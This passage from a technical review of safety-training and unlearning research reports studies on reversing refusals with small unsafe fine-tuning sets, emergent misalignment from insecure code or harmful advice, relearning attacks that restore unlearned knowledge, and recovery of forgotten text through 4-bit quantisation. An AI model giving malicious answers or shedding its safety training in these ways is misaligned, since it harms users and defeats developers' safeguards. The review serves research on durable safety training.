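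Ordinary fine-tuning did about as much damage as NPO, and more in the Qwen model, so pushing is not the only cause of the spread. The retain set, however, repaired the damage from fine-tuning better than the damage from NPO. This fits the idea that the effects of pushing are harder to confine, although the Qwen model also lost more general knowledge from fine-tuning than from NPO. Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured lost refusals, which are milder than the malicious answers Betley and colleagues reported.

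After NPO, the Mistral model's refusals of biased requests had fallen by more than half, while its score on a standard knowledge test had dropped only from 59.1% to 58.0%. Developers would probably stop training if that score fell too far, as Mushtaq and colleagues did, but a drop this small gives almost no warning that refusals have fallen.

The Mistral model's activations in an early layer, before any unlearning, may explain why one intervention spread more than the other. The cybersecurity direction mainly resembled the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction resembled the activations for every other subject. This is only a correlation across two interventions, but it suggests that a forget set on a single subject doesn't necessarily target a narrow part of the model's representations.

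### What the successful pushes have in common

The methods that pushed a model away from a checkpoint and left it usable applied the push to a narrow target and used a separate pull to preserve everything else. Circuit breakers change the activations behind harmful answers and hold those behind ordinary conversations in place. SCRUB similarly pushes the model away from the checkpoint on some examples and pulls it toward the checkpoint on the rest.

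Zhang and colleagues tested how much the pull contributes by adding an ordinary training loss on the retain set to NPO and varying its weight from 0 to 5. The model's general usefulness rose steadily with the weight, while forgetting improved until the weight reached about 2 and then got worse. They think the retain set preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as the retrained model does. NPO with this added loss was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors convincingly while keeping most of its usefulness. It could also make the model forget 50% of the authors with a retain weight of 5, and 90% with a weight of 12.

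Gradient ascent still collapsed when Zhang and colleagues gave it the same forget set and retain loss as NPO, so a narrow target and a pull weren't enough to prevent this. The successful methods also limit the push. NPO's push fades, the circuit-breaker loss stops pushing once the model's representations are at a right angle to the original ones, SCRUB's developers stop once the forget error has risen without harm to the retain set, and the developer chooses the length of a task vector.

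The pull also protects only what the retain set covers well. Mushtaq and colleagues included refusals from every affected subject and tried up to three retained examples for each example to forget. The Mistral model's refusal rate on medical and legal questions still fell from 46% to 26%, though without the retain set it fell to 17%. A developer who pushes a model away from a checkpoint therefore needs to separately test the subjects closest to the target, including those already in the retain set.

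## Do fine-tuned models return to their earlier behaviour?

In every experiment so far, new data, a pull term or a push term moved the model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a further cause, which is that fine-tuned models tend to go back toward their pretrained behaviour, like a stretched spring. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs, and rebound, the return toward pretrained behaviour when training is reversed. They report that rebound is quicker the more alignment training the model has had.

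If models tend to return to their earlier behaviour by themselves, as a spring does, almost any later training could undo the safety training. If they return only through ordinary learning, when the new data reward the old behaviour, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can concentrate on what the new data contain.

### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model assigns probability $p$, so likely tokens take few bits and a lower training loss means a shorter file. Ji and colleagues use this to treat all the stages of training as compressing one pool of text. Their idealised model records how often each continuation appears in the pool, up to a depth that grows with the model's size.

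Let $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ be the sizes of the pretraining data, the alignment data and a later fine-tuning dataset, and let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of some continuation in each. The model then gives that continuation the probability

$$p=\frac{N_1p_1+N_2p_2+N_3p_3}{N_1+N_2+N_3}.$$

The theorem covers the case where the third dataset (size $N_3$) is much smaller than the alignment dataset ($N_2$), which is itself much smaller than the pretraining dataset ($N_1$). As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly $N_1/N_2$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

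A shorter argument gives the same ratio. Before the third dataset arrives, the model minimises the total loss $N_1L_1+N_2L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are its average losses on the first two datasets. Near a minimum, a small change in the model leaves the total almost unchanged, so

$$\Delta L_2\approx-\frac{N_1}{N_2}\,\Delta L_1.$$

Suppose there are a million pretraining examples and a thousand alignment examples. If training on a small third dataset raises the average loss on the alignment data by 0.1, it lowers the average loss on the pretraining data by 0.0001.

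The minus sign differs from Ji and colleagues' theorem, which gives both changes the same sign. The signs must be opposite when the model fits the pool exactly and the third dataset is small. The ratio also doesn't determine which of the two datasets the model will fit worse. If the third dataset contains more refusals, for example, the fit to the alignment data improves. The compression argument therefore explains why the fit to the alignment data changes more, but the direction of the change depends on the later data.

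Ji and colleagues compare the first two datasets to springs joined end to end. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and stretch corresponds to the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset. The same force acts on both springs, so the stiffer one stretches less. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes the same work differently. In its version, pretraining pulls on the model, and deeper alignment takes the model further from its resting state, so it springs back harder. The analogy with two springs doesn't imply this, because in it a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should stretch less under a given force.

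The theorem also makes strong assumptions. Real training uses the datasets in order, and the latest one has far more influence than its share of the pooled data. For example, a few thousand safety examples can transform the answers of a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. The proof treats the datasets as independent, although safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts are closely related. It also assumes that probability is spread over continuations according to a Pareto distribution with the same parameters in every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

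### Resistance

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues ran one pass of SFT and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. Training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers continues the alignment, while training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers moves it back toward its earlier behaviour.

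Going back gave a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons, by margins of 0.0002 to 0.096. The comparisons covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward.

A lower loss has more than one possible cause. When a model $Q$ trains on text from a model $P$, its initial loss is

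$$H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where the entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable $P$'s text is. The loss can be low because $Q$ is close to $P$ or because $P$ writes predictable text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. All the checkpoints had also had some alignment training, so no comparison involved returning to the pretrained model itself. And since the later checkpoint grew out of the earlier one, going back takes it over familiar ground. That could make the return easier even if pretraining exerted no pull at all.

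### Rebound

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the experiment with film reviews, training the models on positive reviews and then negative ones, and used a classifier to measure how often the models generated positive text.

Models trained on more safe or positive data started with better scores, but their scores fell faster once the opposed training began and ended up worse. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret this as rebound dominating while the model is far from its pretrained distribution, and resistance dominating once it is close.

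The effect grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same trend with more pretraining. Checkpoints taken between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens also showed it on the reviews. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded, and the pattern also appeared when DPO replaced SFT in the second stage.

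A model's safety rate can fall quickly at the start of fine-tuning on unsafe examples even if nothing pulls the model back toward its earlier behaviour. A model that almost always gives safe answers has a high loss on unsafe ones, so its first updates are large. If every 100 unsafe examples close half the remaining gap between a model's safety rate and a final level of 20%, a model that starts at 95% falls by 37.5 points over the first 100 examples, and one that starts at 80% falls by 30. Both then fall more slowly.

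However, the first model in this example always stays safer than the second, whereas Ji and colleagues' models trained on a larger amount of safe data ended up less safe. Neither this simple kind of error correction nor the compression theorem explains that result. The theorem assumes that the later dataset is much smaller than the alignment dataset, but in some of these runs the later dataset was twice as large.

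### Reversal or spontaneous return?

The second stage rewarded unsafe answers, so the fall in safety shows that a little data can reverse safety training, but not that the models would have become unsafe without such data. Ji and colleagues also ran the review experiment in the opposite order, with negative reviews first, and saw the same pattern. The pretrained model presumably scores between the two extremes, so in either order a return to it would look like ordinary learning from the new data, at least until the score passed the pretrained level.

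A second training stage after safety training, using data that rewards neither safe nor unsafe answers, could separate the two explanations. If models tend to return to earlier behaviour, the safety rate should drift back to its level before safety training and stop there. Otherwise, it should stay roughly the same or move by an amount that depends on the dataset. A second test would apply neutral data to a safe model that had been made unsafe. If this model became safer, that would be a return to its earlier state. If both models became less safe, the neutral training would be damaging safety.

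The choice of dataset seems to matter a great deal, even when the data are harmless. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics weakened refusals far more than training on film reviews did. A pull toward pretrained behaviour could still play a part, but its effect would have to depend heavily on the fine-tuning data.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed models through very long training without opposed data. They pretrained small transformers with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language. In one version, the grammar offered six ways to expand each symbol, and the fine-tuning text used only three. The models' use of the other three fell from 50% to nearly zero and stayed low for up to ten million steps.

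Random variation between batches moved the weights steadily further from the pretrained ones. Even with a term pulling the model toward the pretrained weights, the deleted expansions hardly came back. The old behaviour did not return just because training continued, but this stage was not neutral either, because its data kept reinforcing the intervention.

### The rebound force and the driving force

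*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) calculates how a single step of SFT changes an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, which the paper calls the identity kernel, an answer is one token, and each token's score before normalisation responds only to the error on that token.

Let $q^+$ be the model's distribution over answers when it gives an aligned one, $q^-$ its distribution when it doesn't, and $p$ the distribution of answers in the training data. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the score by approximately

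$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(q^+-q^-)\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i(q_i^+)^2+(1-S)\sum_i(q_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The driving force is positive if the training data overlap more with the model's aligned answers than with its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model. It includes a sum of squared probabilities for each set of answers, which is larger when the set is narrower. The sum is 1 for a single fixed refusal and 0.1 for ten equally likely refusals.

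The table shows both forces for several starting points and datasets, assuming the model also has ten equally likely harmful answers. The factor $S(1-S)$ is 0.09 in every row, so the totals can be compared directly.

| Aligned answers | Number of refusals | Training data | Driving force | Rebound force | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | Harmful answers | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
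| 90% | 10 | Refusals | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| 90% | 10 | All answers equally | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 90% | 1 | All answers equally | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| 10% | 10 | All answers equally | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Harmful data lower the score nine times as fast as additional refusals raise it. A model with one refusal loses alignment about eleven times as fast as one with ten. In the last row, the rebound force makes a mostly misaligned model more aligned.

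Despite its name, the "rebound force" has no earlier checkpoint in its formula. With ten refusals and ten harmful answers, the force is zero when the model is 50% aligned, whatever its score was before the intervention. The force acts only during training. An SFT update depends on the difference between the probabilities in the data, which produce the driving force, and the model's current probabilities, which produce the rebound force. If the training data followed the model's own distribution, the two forces would cancel exactly.

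For full answers, Huang and colleagues sum similar terms over all token positions and contexts. They use a kernel, which here is a large table of how strongly training on one token in one context affects the others. They assume that the relative pattern of these effects stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Measuring the kernel or the forces in a large model is impractical, so their experiments test only whether the overall behaviour fits the theory.

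### Reversal in both directions

Huang and colleagues trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the safety experiment, they trained Llama and Gemma models first on safe answers and then on unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. The safety rate quickly fell back to its starting level. In another experiment, they induced emergent misalignment by training on harmful advice, then removed most of the misalignment with only a few steps of training on good advice.

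Both results are compatible with elasticity in the sense of a return to pretraining, since each model went back toward its starting level. But in both experiments, the second stage of training again opposed the first. The results mainly extend the finding about reversibility by showing that a developer can undo recent misalignment about as easily as an attacker can undo recent safety training.

The three papers differ on how the length of the first stage affects the return to earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues saw a faster fall after more alignment data. Huang and colleagues saw a rapid return regardless of how long the first stage lasted. In Luo and colleagues' artificial language, the return took more steps after longer fine-tuning, because the deleted expansions had become less probable.

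Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. In the example with safety rates of 95% and 80%, the safer model's rate falls faster at first but takes longer to reach any given lower level. Ji and colleagues emphasised the initial fall, while Luo and colleagues counted the steps needed to restore the old behaviour. The difference in measures doesn't explain why some of Ji and colleagues' models trained on more safe data finished with lower scores.

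### Narrow refusals and an almost neutral second stage

The formula predicts that narrow refusals are easier to lose. To test this, Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful requests with four sets of safe answers. The narrowest set used only one sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The next used ten such sentences. The third contained ordinary safe answers from another model, and the fourth contained rewrites of these in ten styles, from poetic to technical.

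Models trained on the narrower sets had a lower safety rate in the first stage. They also lost safety faster than the others during later training on unsafe answers, when compared at the same safety rate. The pattern persisted when the second stage used Alpaca's general instructions instead of unsafe answers. A developer can train on varied refusals in response, even if the theory remains unsettled.

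The Alpaca run is the closest these experiments come to a neutral second stage, but it has two weaknesses. Alpaca mostly shows a model complying with instructions, which may itself weaken refusals. Huang and colleagues had also trained every model on the same Alpaca data before the first stage to teach it to follow instructions, so the second stage repeated the training that had produced the pre-intervention checkpoint. A fall in safety could reflect that repetition instead of a general tendency to return to earlier behaviour. A cleaner test would use an unfamiliar dataset that has no bearing on whether to comply or refuse.

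### Faster relearning from the same score

Huang and colleagues then added a third stage, which reused the first stage's data. It started from checkpoints whose scores had returned to within 0.5 percentage points of their level before the first stage for safety, and within 3 points for misalignment. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned its behaviour faster, an effect Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. It appeared for safe answers, harmful advice and both kinds of film review. A model that no longer shows emergent misalignment can therefore become misaligned again after only a few steps on harmful data.

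They also looked for traces of the first stage before the third stage began. In one Gemma run, the typical per-token probability of the original safe answers was 25% before safety training. After safety training and its reversal, it was 32% with 128 steps of safety training and 35% with 1,024, even though the safety rate had returned to its starting level. Additional training on the same prompts may explain some of the initial rise, but it less easily explains the further rise with longer safety training. A pull toward pretraining is compatible with these traces but doesn't explain why they depend on the model's history.

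Faster relearning also occurs with individual facts. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a given fact, one copy learned the correct answer, a second saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts.

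When Zhou taught the correct answers again, the first copy improved faster than the second. The third improved no faster than the second, so familiarity with the question can't explain the first copy's advantage. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning comparable new facts. The first copy still slightly favoured the correct answer when relearning began, but an advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

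Two models can give nearly identical outputs and still differ in how quickly they learn an unwanted capability. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a model that had such a capability to imitate one that had never had it, until the KL divergence between their outputs was close to zero. When both models then trained on the unwanted material, the imitator learned the capability significantly faster. A randomly initialised network trained to give the same outputs did not learn it as quickly as the imitator, so the difference must come from what the imitator's weights retained from before.

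Luo and colleagues observed this kind of retention inside their models. Long after the models had stopped producing the deleted expansions, they still interpreted them correctly in prompts. The internal representations behind this ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the models relearned most kinds of deleted expansion much faster than a new network learned them, but they lost most of this advantage after the breakdown.

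Tripling the learning rate made the behaviour disappear about three times as fast, but the representations about nine times as fast. One would expect this if a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour while random noise erodes the representations, because random steps partly cancel and cover distance more slowly.

A strong enough pull toward the pretrained weights stopped this erosion without restoring the behaviour. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, could speed it up. A developer who uses a pull term while trying to remove a capability could therefore see the expected change in behaviour and still preserve what the model needs to relearn the capability.

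Luo and colleagues found the same sequence in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its ability to understand French declined only after that. If French text returned before this decline, the model recovered immediately. Only some tests on larger code models reproduced this delay.

Traces of misalignment can also remain after training removes the misaligned behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on correct health information. An internal feature associated with a toxic persona became less active but didn't return to its original level. Such a feature might give developers some warning that misalignment could come back, but the measurement alone doesn't show how easily it would.

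### A cure that depended on answer length

*An Emergent Mirage* trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In the initial results, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. If this result held, brief training on safe advice would provide lasting protection, the opposite of what rehearsal priming predicts.

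However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, so its apparent immunity had depended on the difference in length. The main results come from one model and one subject, with eight test questions and 50 answers to each, though the researchers saw similar trends with medical advice. They don't dispute that emergent misalignment exists, but they conclude that earlier work may overstate how robust it is.

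The corrected result fits rehearsal priming better but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment didn't compare relearning speeds from matched scores. The result also suggests a possible weakness in Huang and colleagues' safety experiment. Their safe answers came from a Qwen model and their unsafe answers from BeaverTails, so the two sets probably differed in style as well as in safety. Some of the faster relearning in the third stage may have been a return to a familiar style. Matching the answers for length and style would show how much of the faster relearning concerned safety.

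## Does distance from the original model predict recovery of unlearned material?

A model that has stopped showing a behaviour can still relearn it quickly, and developers would like to know this before release. Weight distance from the pre-intervention checkpoint could predict this, and anyone with both checkpoints can compute it without further training. Most tests of this measure come from unlearning, where researchers can measure how much of the removed material returns. In image classifiers, models that moved further from the original relearned less. In language models the link is much weaker, and which weights moved seems to matter more than how far they moved.

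### Recovery without the forgotten examples

The main evidence that distance predicts recovery comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set for comparison. In the main experiments, they trained a network with about 11 million weights to sort 50,000 small images into ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 images of aeroplanes.

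A network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so forgetting the picture doesn't change its answer. The researchers therefore chose atypical images, which a network mostly gets right by memorising them. The retrained network classified slightly under half of these correctly. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breakers, reduced the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level.

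The researchers then fine-tuned each network for ten passes over the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100% in the networks unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breakers or random relabelling, but did not change in the retrained network. The recovered accuracy must therefore have come from information that the unlearned networks still held.

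A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, would not have detected this. The attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data, and random guessing succeeds 50% of the time. The attack succeeded 51.6% of the time against SCRUB and 52.2% against the retrained network.

Recovery was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new images of the same kind instead of the retain set. The original weights fit the retain set particularly well, which may be why training on it again moved the model back toward them.

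### Moving the weights on purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues then compared how far each method had moved the weights. The methods that allowed the most recovery had moved them least. Two older methods, which train on the retain set while shrinking the weights, had moved them further and resisted relearning better. Without the shrinking, training on the retain set did not unlearn the images at all.

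The linear mode connectivity results were similar. Accuracy stayed high along the straight line in weight space from the original network to the one unlearned with SCRUB, but it dropped partway along the lines from the original to the retrained network and to the networks whose weights had shrunk.

Unlearning methods differ in many ways besides distance, so the researchers built three methods that separate the networks deliberately. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network about 66 units. Weight Dist Reg uses an explicit push term and minimises

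$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|_2.$$

Connectivity-based fine-tuning is meant to create a loss barrier between the original and current weights. It raises the loss at their midpoint while lowering the current network's loss on the retain set.

The noise and the distance term each made models much more resistant to relearning than the earlier methods did. Connectivity-based fine-tuning created a larger barrier than the other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little and protected less against relearning. It did work well on a harder dataset with 100 classes. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does.

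The methods that resisted relearning best generally had the lowest test accuracy. After 100 passes of unlearning with noise, the network classified 86.0% of new images correctly, and 89.6% after the relearning attack. A network that had barely changed from the original scored 93.8%.

The distance term also needed tuning. It failed when the researchers reused a smaller network's settings on one with twice as many weights. On higher-resolution images, it left accuracy on the forget set at 84.4%, hardly lower than SCRUB's 85.7%. Fine-tuning on the retain set then lowered accuracy to 73.9% with the distance term and raised it to 93.4% with SCRUB, while the retrained network ended at 63.5%. Most of the distance term's benefit on these images therefore appeared during fine-tuning, after unlearning was supposed to be finished.

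### Does distance itself protect?

Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately increased the distance and the unlearning became more durable, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But adding noise also destroys information throughout the network, and fine-tuning on the retain set restores only what that set requires. This loss of information could cause both the distance and the durability.

Distance from the original model can't by itself protect an unlearned model from relearning. Reordering the network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, can move its weights very far from the original ones without changing the function it computes. Gradient descent also changes the reordered network in the same way as before, so it relearns the material exactly as fast.

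The same doubt applies to a result in language models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the REPO method changed the weights much more than DPO or NPO did and resisted relearning better. The paper attributes the larger changes to REPO's adversarial pressure on the activations in the model's last block, but that pressure might equally explain the resistance.

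Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, analyse durability without using distance. They measure how far a model's error on the forgotten data remains above its minimum during relearning, added up over the whole run. For gradient descent on a convex loss $L$, with suitable step sizes, they prove that this total is at most

$$\kappa\,\big(L(\theta)-L_{\min}\big),$$

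where $\kappa$ is the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature on the forgotten data. A model can therefore be slow to relearn because it starts with a high loss or because the loss surface is awkward to descend. Their unlearning method still moves the weights, by mixing in fresh random noise at every step, but the bound contains no term for how far they go.

### Two edits of the same length

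This example with a two-weight model shows why equal distances from the original can give very different protection against recovery. The model's output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 3. The question it should forget has inputs $(1,\,1)$, so the original output is 6. A question it should still answer has inputs $(0,\,1)$ and a correct output of 3.

Edit A sets $w_1$ to zero, and edit B sets $w_2$ to zero. Each edit moves the model 3 units and lowers its output on the forgotten question from 6 to 3. Both edited models are then trained on the retained question. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input, and the input for $w_1$ is zero on this question, so $w_1$ never moves.

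| | Weights after the edit | Weights after training | Output on the forgotten question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit A | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Edit B | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 |

Edit B also damaged the retained question, and repairing that damage restored the forgotten answer. Edit A survives because the follow-up data don't involve the weight it changed. It loses this protection if the attacker also has the forgotten question, because training on both questions moves $w_1$ too and returns both models to $(3,\,3)$.

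### Scoring which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* turns this reasoning into a score for language models, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input channel $j$ to output $i$, let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the typical sizes of that channel's activation on forget and retain data. Two importance scores compare them:

$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon}.$$

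The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $D$ holds the squared change in each weight, then

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D).$$

A high score means unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data. In the two-weight example, suppose the first input were a tenth as strong as the second in the retained question. Edit A would then score about 0.90 and edit B about −0.90, even though the edits are the same length.

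Computing FRAG takes about 25 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model, while the shortest relearning attack in the study takes about 30 minutes. The researchers tested it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. Recovery is the rise in this share after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together.

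The main comparison covered 30 checkpoints from five unlearning methods, three forget-set sizes and the two models, excluding checkpoints that had collapsed. The table gives rank correlations with recovery, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery.

| Predictor and checkpoints | Both models | 1B model | 3B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, all checkpoints | −0.36 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
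| Distance, without FRP | −0.10 | −0.36 | +0.13 |
| FRAG, all checkpoints | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.72 |
| FRAG, without FRP | −0.74 | −0.85 | −0.71 |

FRP, the researchers' own unlearning method, sets to zero the weights that matter most for the forget set relative to the retain set. Because FRP follows the same principle as FRAG, including it might inflate FRAG's correlation. Leaving FRP out barely weakened that correlation but removed most of the correlation for distance, which changed sign in the larger model.

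Results for individual methods show where distance goes wrong. These come from the one-billion-parameter model after it had to forget 10% of the authors:

| Method | Distance from original | Extraction strength before attack | After attack | General usefulness before attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without the forget set | 3.3 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.593 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.096 | 0.396 | 0.402 |
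| RMU | 1.3 | 0.056 | 0.701 | 0.577 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.275 | 0.499 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 0.062 | 0.121 | 0.408 |

The model never trained on the forgotten authors resists recovery best, yet it lies only 3.3 units from the original because both started from the same pretrained Llama. Selective pruning, another method that zeroes weights, moved the model about 36 times as far and allowed much more recovery. Distance from the original therefore doesn't reliably show whether the knowledge remains.

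The researchers also added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The noise moved the model nearly as far from the original as FRP did, but lowered its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The noisy model would count as durable if judged by distance, though it had forgotten almost nothing. Weight Distortion differs because it follows the noise with fine-tuning on the retain set, which was counted as part of the unlearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* did not test a distance term like the one that worked for Siddiqui and colleagues.

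### How far to trust the new score

FRAG is better at separating methods that change a few chosen weights from methods that change nearly all of them than at ranking methods within the second group, where scores are tiny and close together. Some of the strong correlation, which is based on only 30 checkpoints, therefore reflects the difference between the two groups.

The result also depends on the measure of importance. Replacing the activation-based measure with Fisher information changed the correlation in the smaller model from −0.92 to +0.57, so higher scores went with more recovery. Two other measures, based on curvature and on gradients, worked nearly as well as the original. A developer using FRAG on a different kind of model would have to check that the chosen measure still worked.

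FRP's durability also came with a drop in usefulness, from 0.593 to 0.408 in the table. At nearly the same distance from the original model, FRP allowed about a third as much recovery as selective pruning, but its usefulness was also lower, at 0.366 against 0.499. In separate runs matched for usefulness, FRP still allowed much less recovery than RMU did.

No method prevented recovery under long attacks. After ten passes over the forget and retain sets, extraction strength reached 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. It also reached 0.365 in the model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors, because that model learned about them from the attack data.

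The amount of forgotten material a model recovers can depend on the text used for later fine-tuning, even when the starting checkpoint is the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on text that contained none of the forgotten examples. Text with a sentence structure similar to those examples brought back more of the forgotten material than text on the same topic did, whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. Any score computed without the fine-tuning text, including distance from the original model, is the same in both cases, so it can't predict this difference.

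### Does recovery retrace the edit?

If unlearned models recover by retracing the path that unlearning took, a longer path might take longer to undo. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for this effect in two-layer networks small enough to interpret from their weights. Each network learned to tell whether a logical formula was true. For example, a formula might be true if A, B, C and D all hold, or if E, F, G and H all hold. Each group is called a clause, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights.

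The researchers removed one clause with each of three methods, then fine-tuned for up to 60 passes. They counted a clause as recovered when the network detected it 80% of the time. The distillation method trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. Distance here is the cosine distance between the old and new clause weights, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

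| Unlearning method | Distance from original | Recovery from the target clause | Recovery from other clauses only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | All runs, median 7 passes | 46% of runs, median 37 passes |
| Subtracting a task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | All runs, median 10 passes | 83% of runs, median 14 passes |
| Distillation | About 1 | All runs, median 17 passes | No runs |

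The distilled network is far from the original, and its unlearning is the most durable. It didn't recover the clause even when trained on a mixture that included the target data. But task vectors moved the weights further than gradient ascent did, and the clause still came back more often and faster after task vectors when the networks were trained on other clauses. Distance again distinguishes the distilled network from the networks that stay close to the original, but it doesn't predict which of the close ones will recover the clause more easily.

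Kodama and colleagues then split each change during recovery into a part along the line of the original edit and a part perpendicular to it. Between 91% and 100% of the change's length lay along the line, even when the fine-tuning data were unrelated to the removed clause. A random change would average about 42% for a clause with four variables, so random drift is a poor explanation.

They interpret this as a directed return to the original encoding, but part of the alignment may have a simpler explanation. The variables in a clause play the same role, so their weights may tend to rise and fall together in any kind of training. The edit and the recovery would then lie along the same line even without a specific tendency to return. The alignment figure also doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line, though the clause's reappearance suggests that the weights moved back.

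This is closer to a spontaneous return than what Ji and colleagues saw in their rebound experiments, because the data didn't directly reward the removed behaviour. However, the clauses shared neurons, so restoring the rest of the formula could also restore the missing clause. Retraining on the retained question had a similar effect after edit B.

### Rounding the weights back

Distance is clearly a cause of one kind of recovery, which happens without any training when a model is quantised. Developers often quantise models to save memory by storing their weights with fewer bits. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a small number of allowed values, 16 with four bits and 256 with eight. If unlearning moved a weight only slightly, the old and new values may round to the same number.

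Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this with gradient ascent and NPO. When these methods included a term to protect the retain set, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Four-bit rounding raised this to 83%. The table shows how closely models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

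| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL pull on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a KL pull on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the allowed values are 25 apart with four bits and about 1.6 apart with eight. Zhang and colleagues describe half that spacing (12.5 or 0.78) as the change needed to alter the rounded value. This holds for a weight that starts on an allowed value, but a smaller change is enough for one near a rounding boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) treats the outcome as a probability. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 1 alters about 4% of the rounded values with four bits and 64% with eight.

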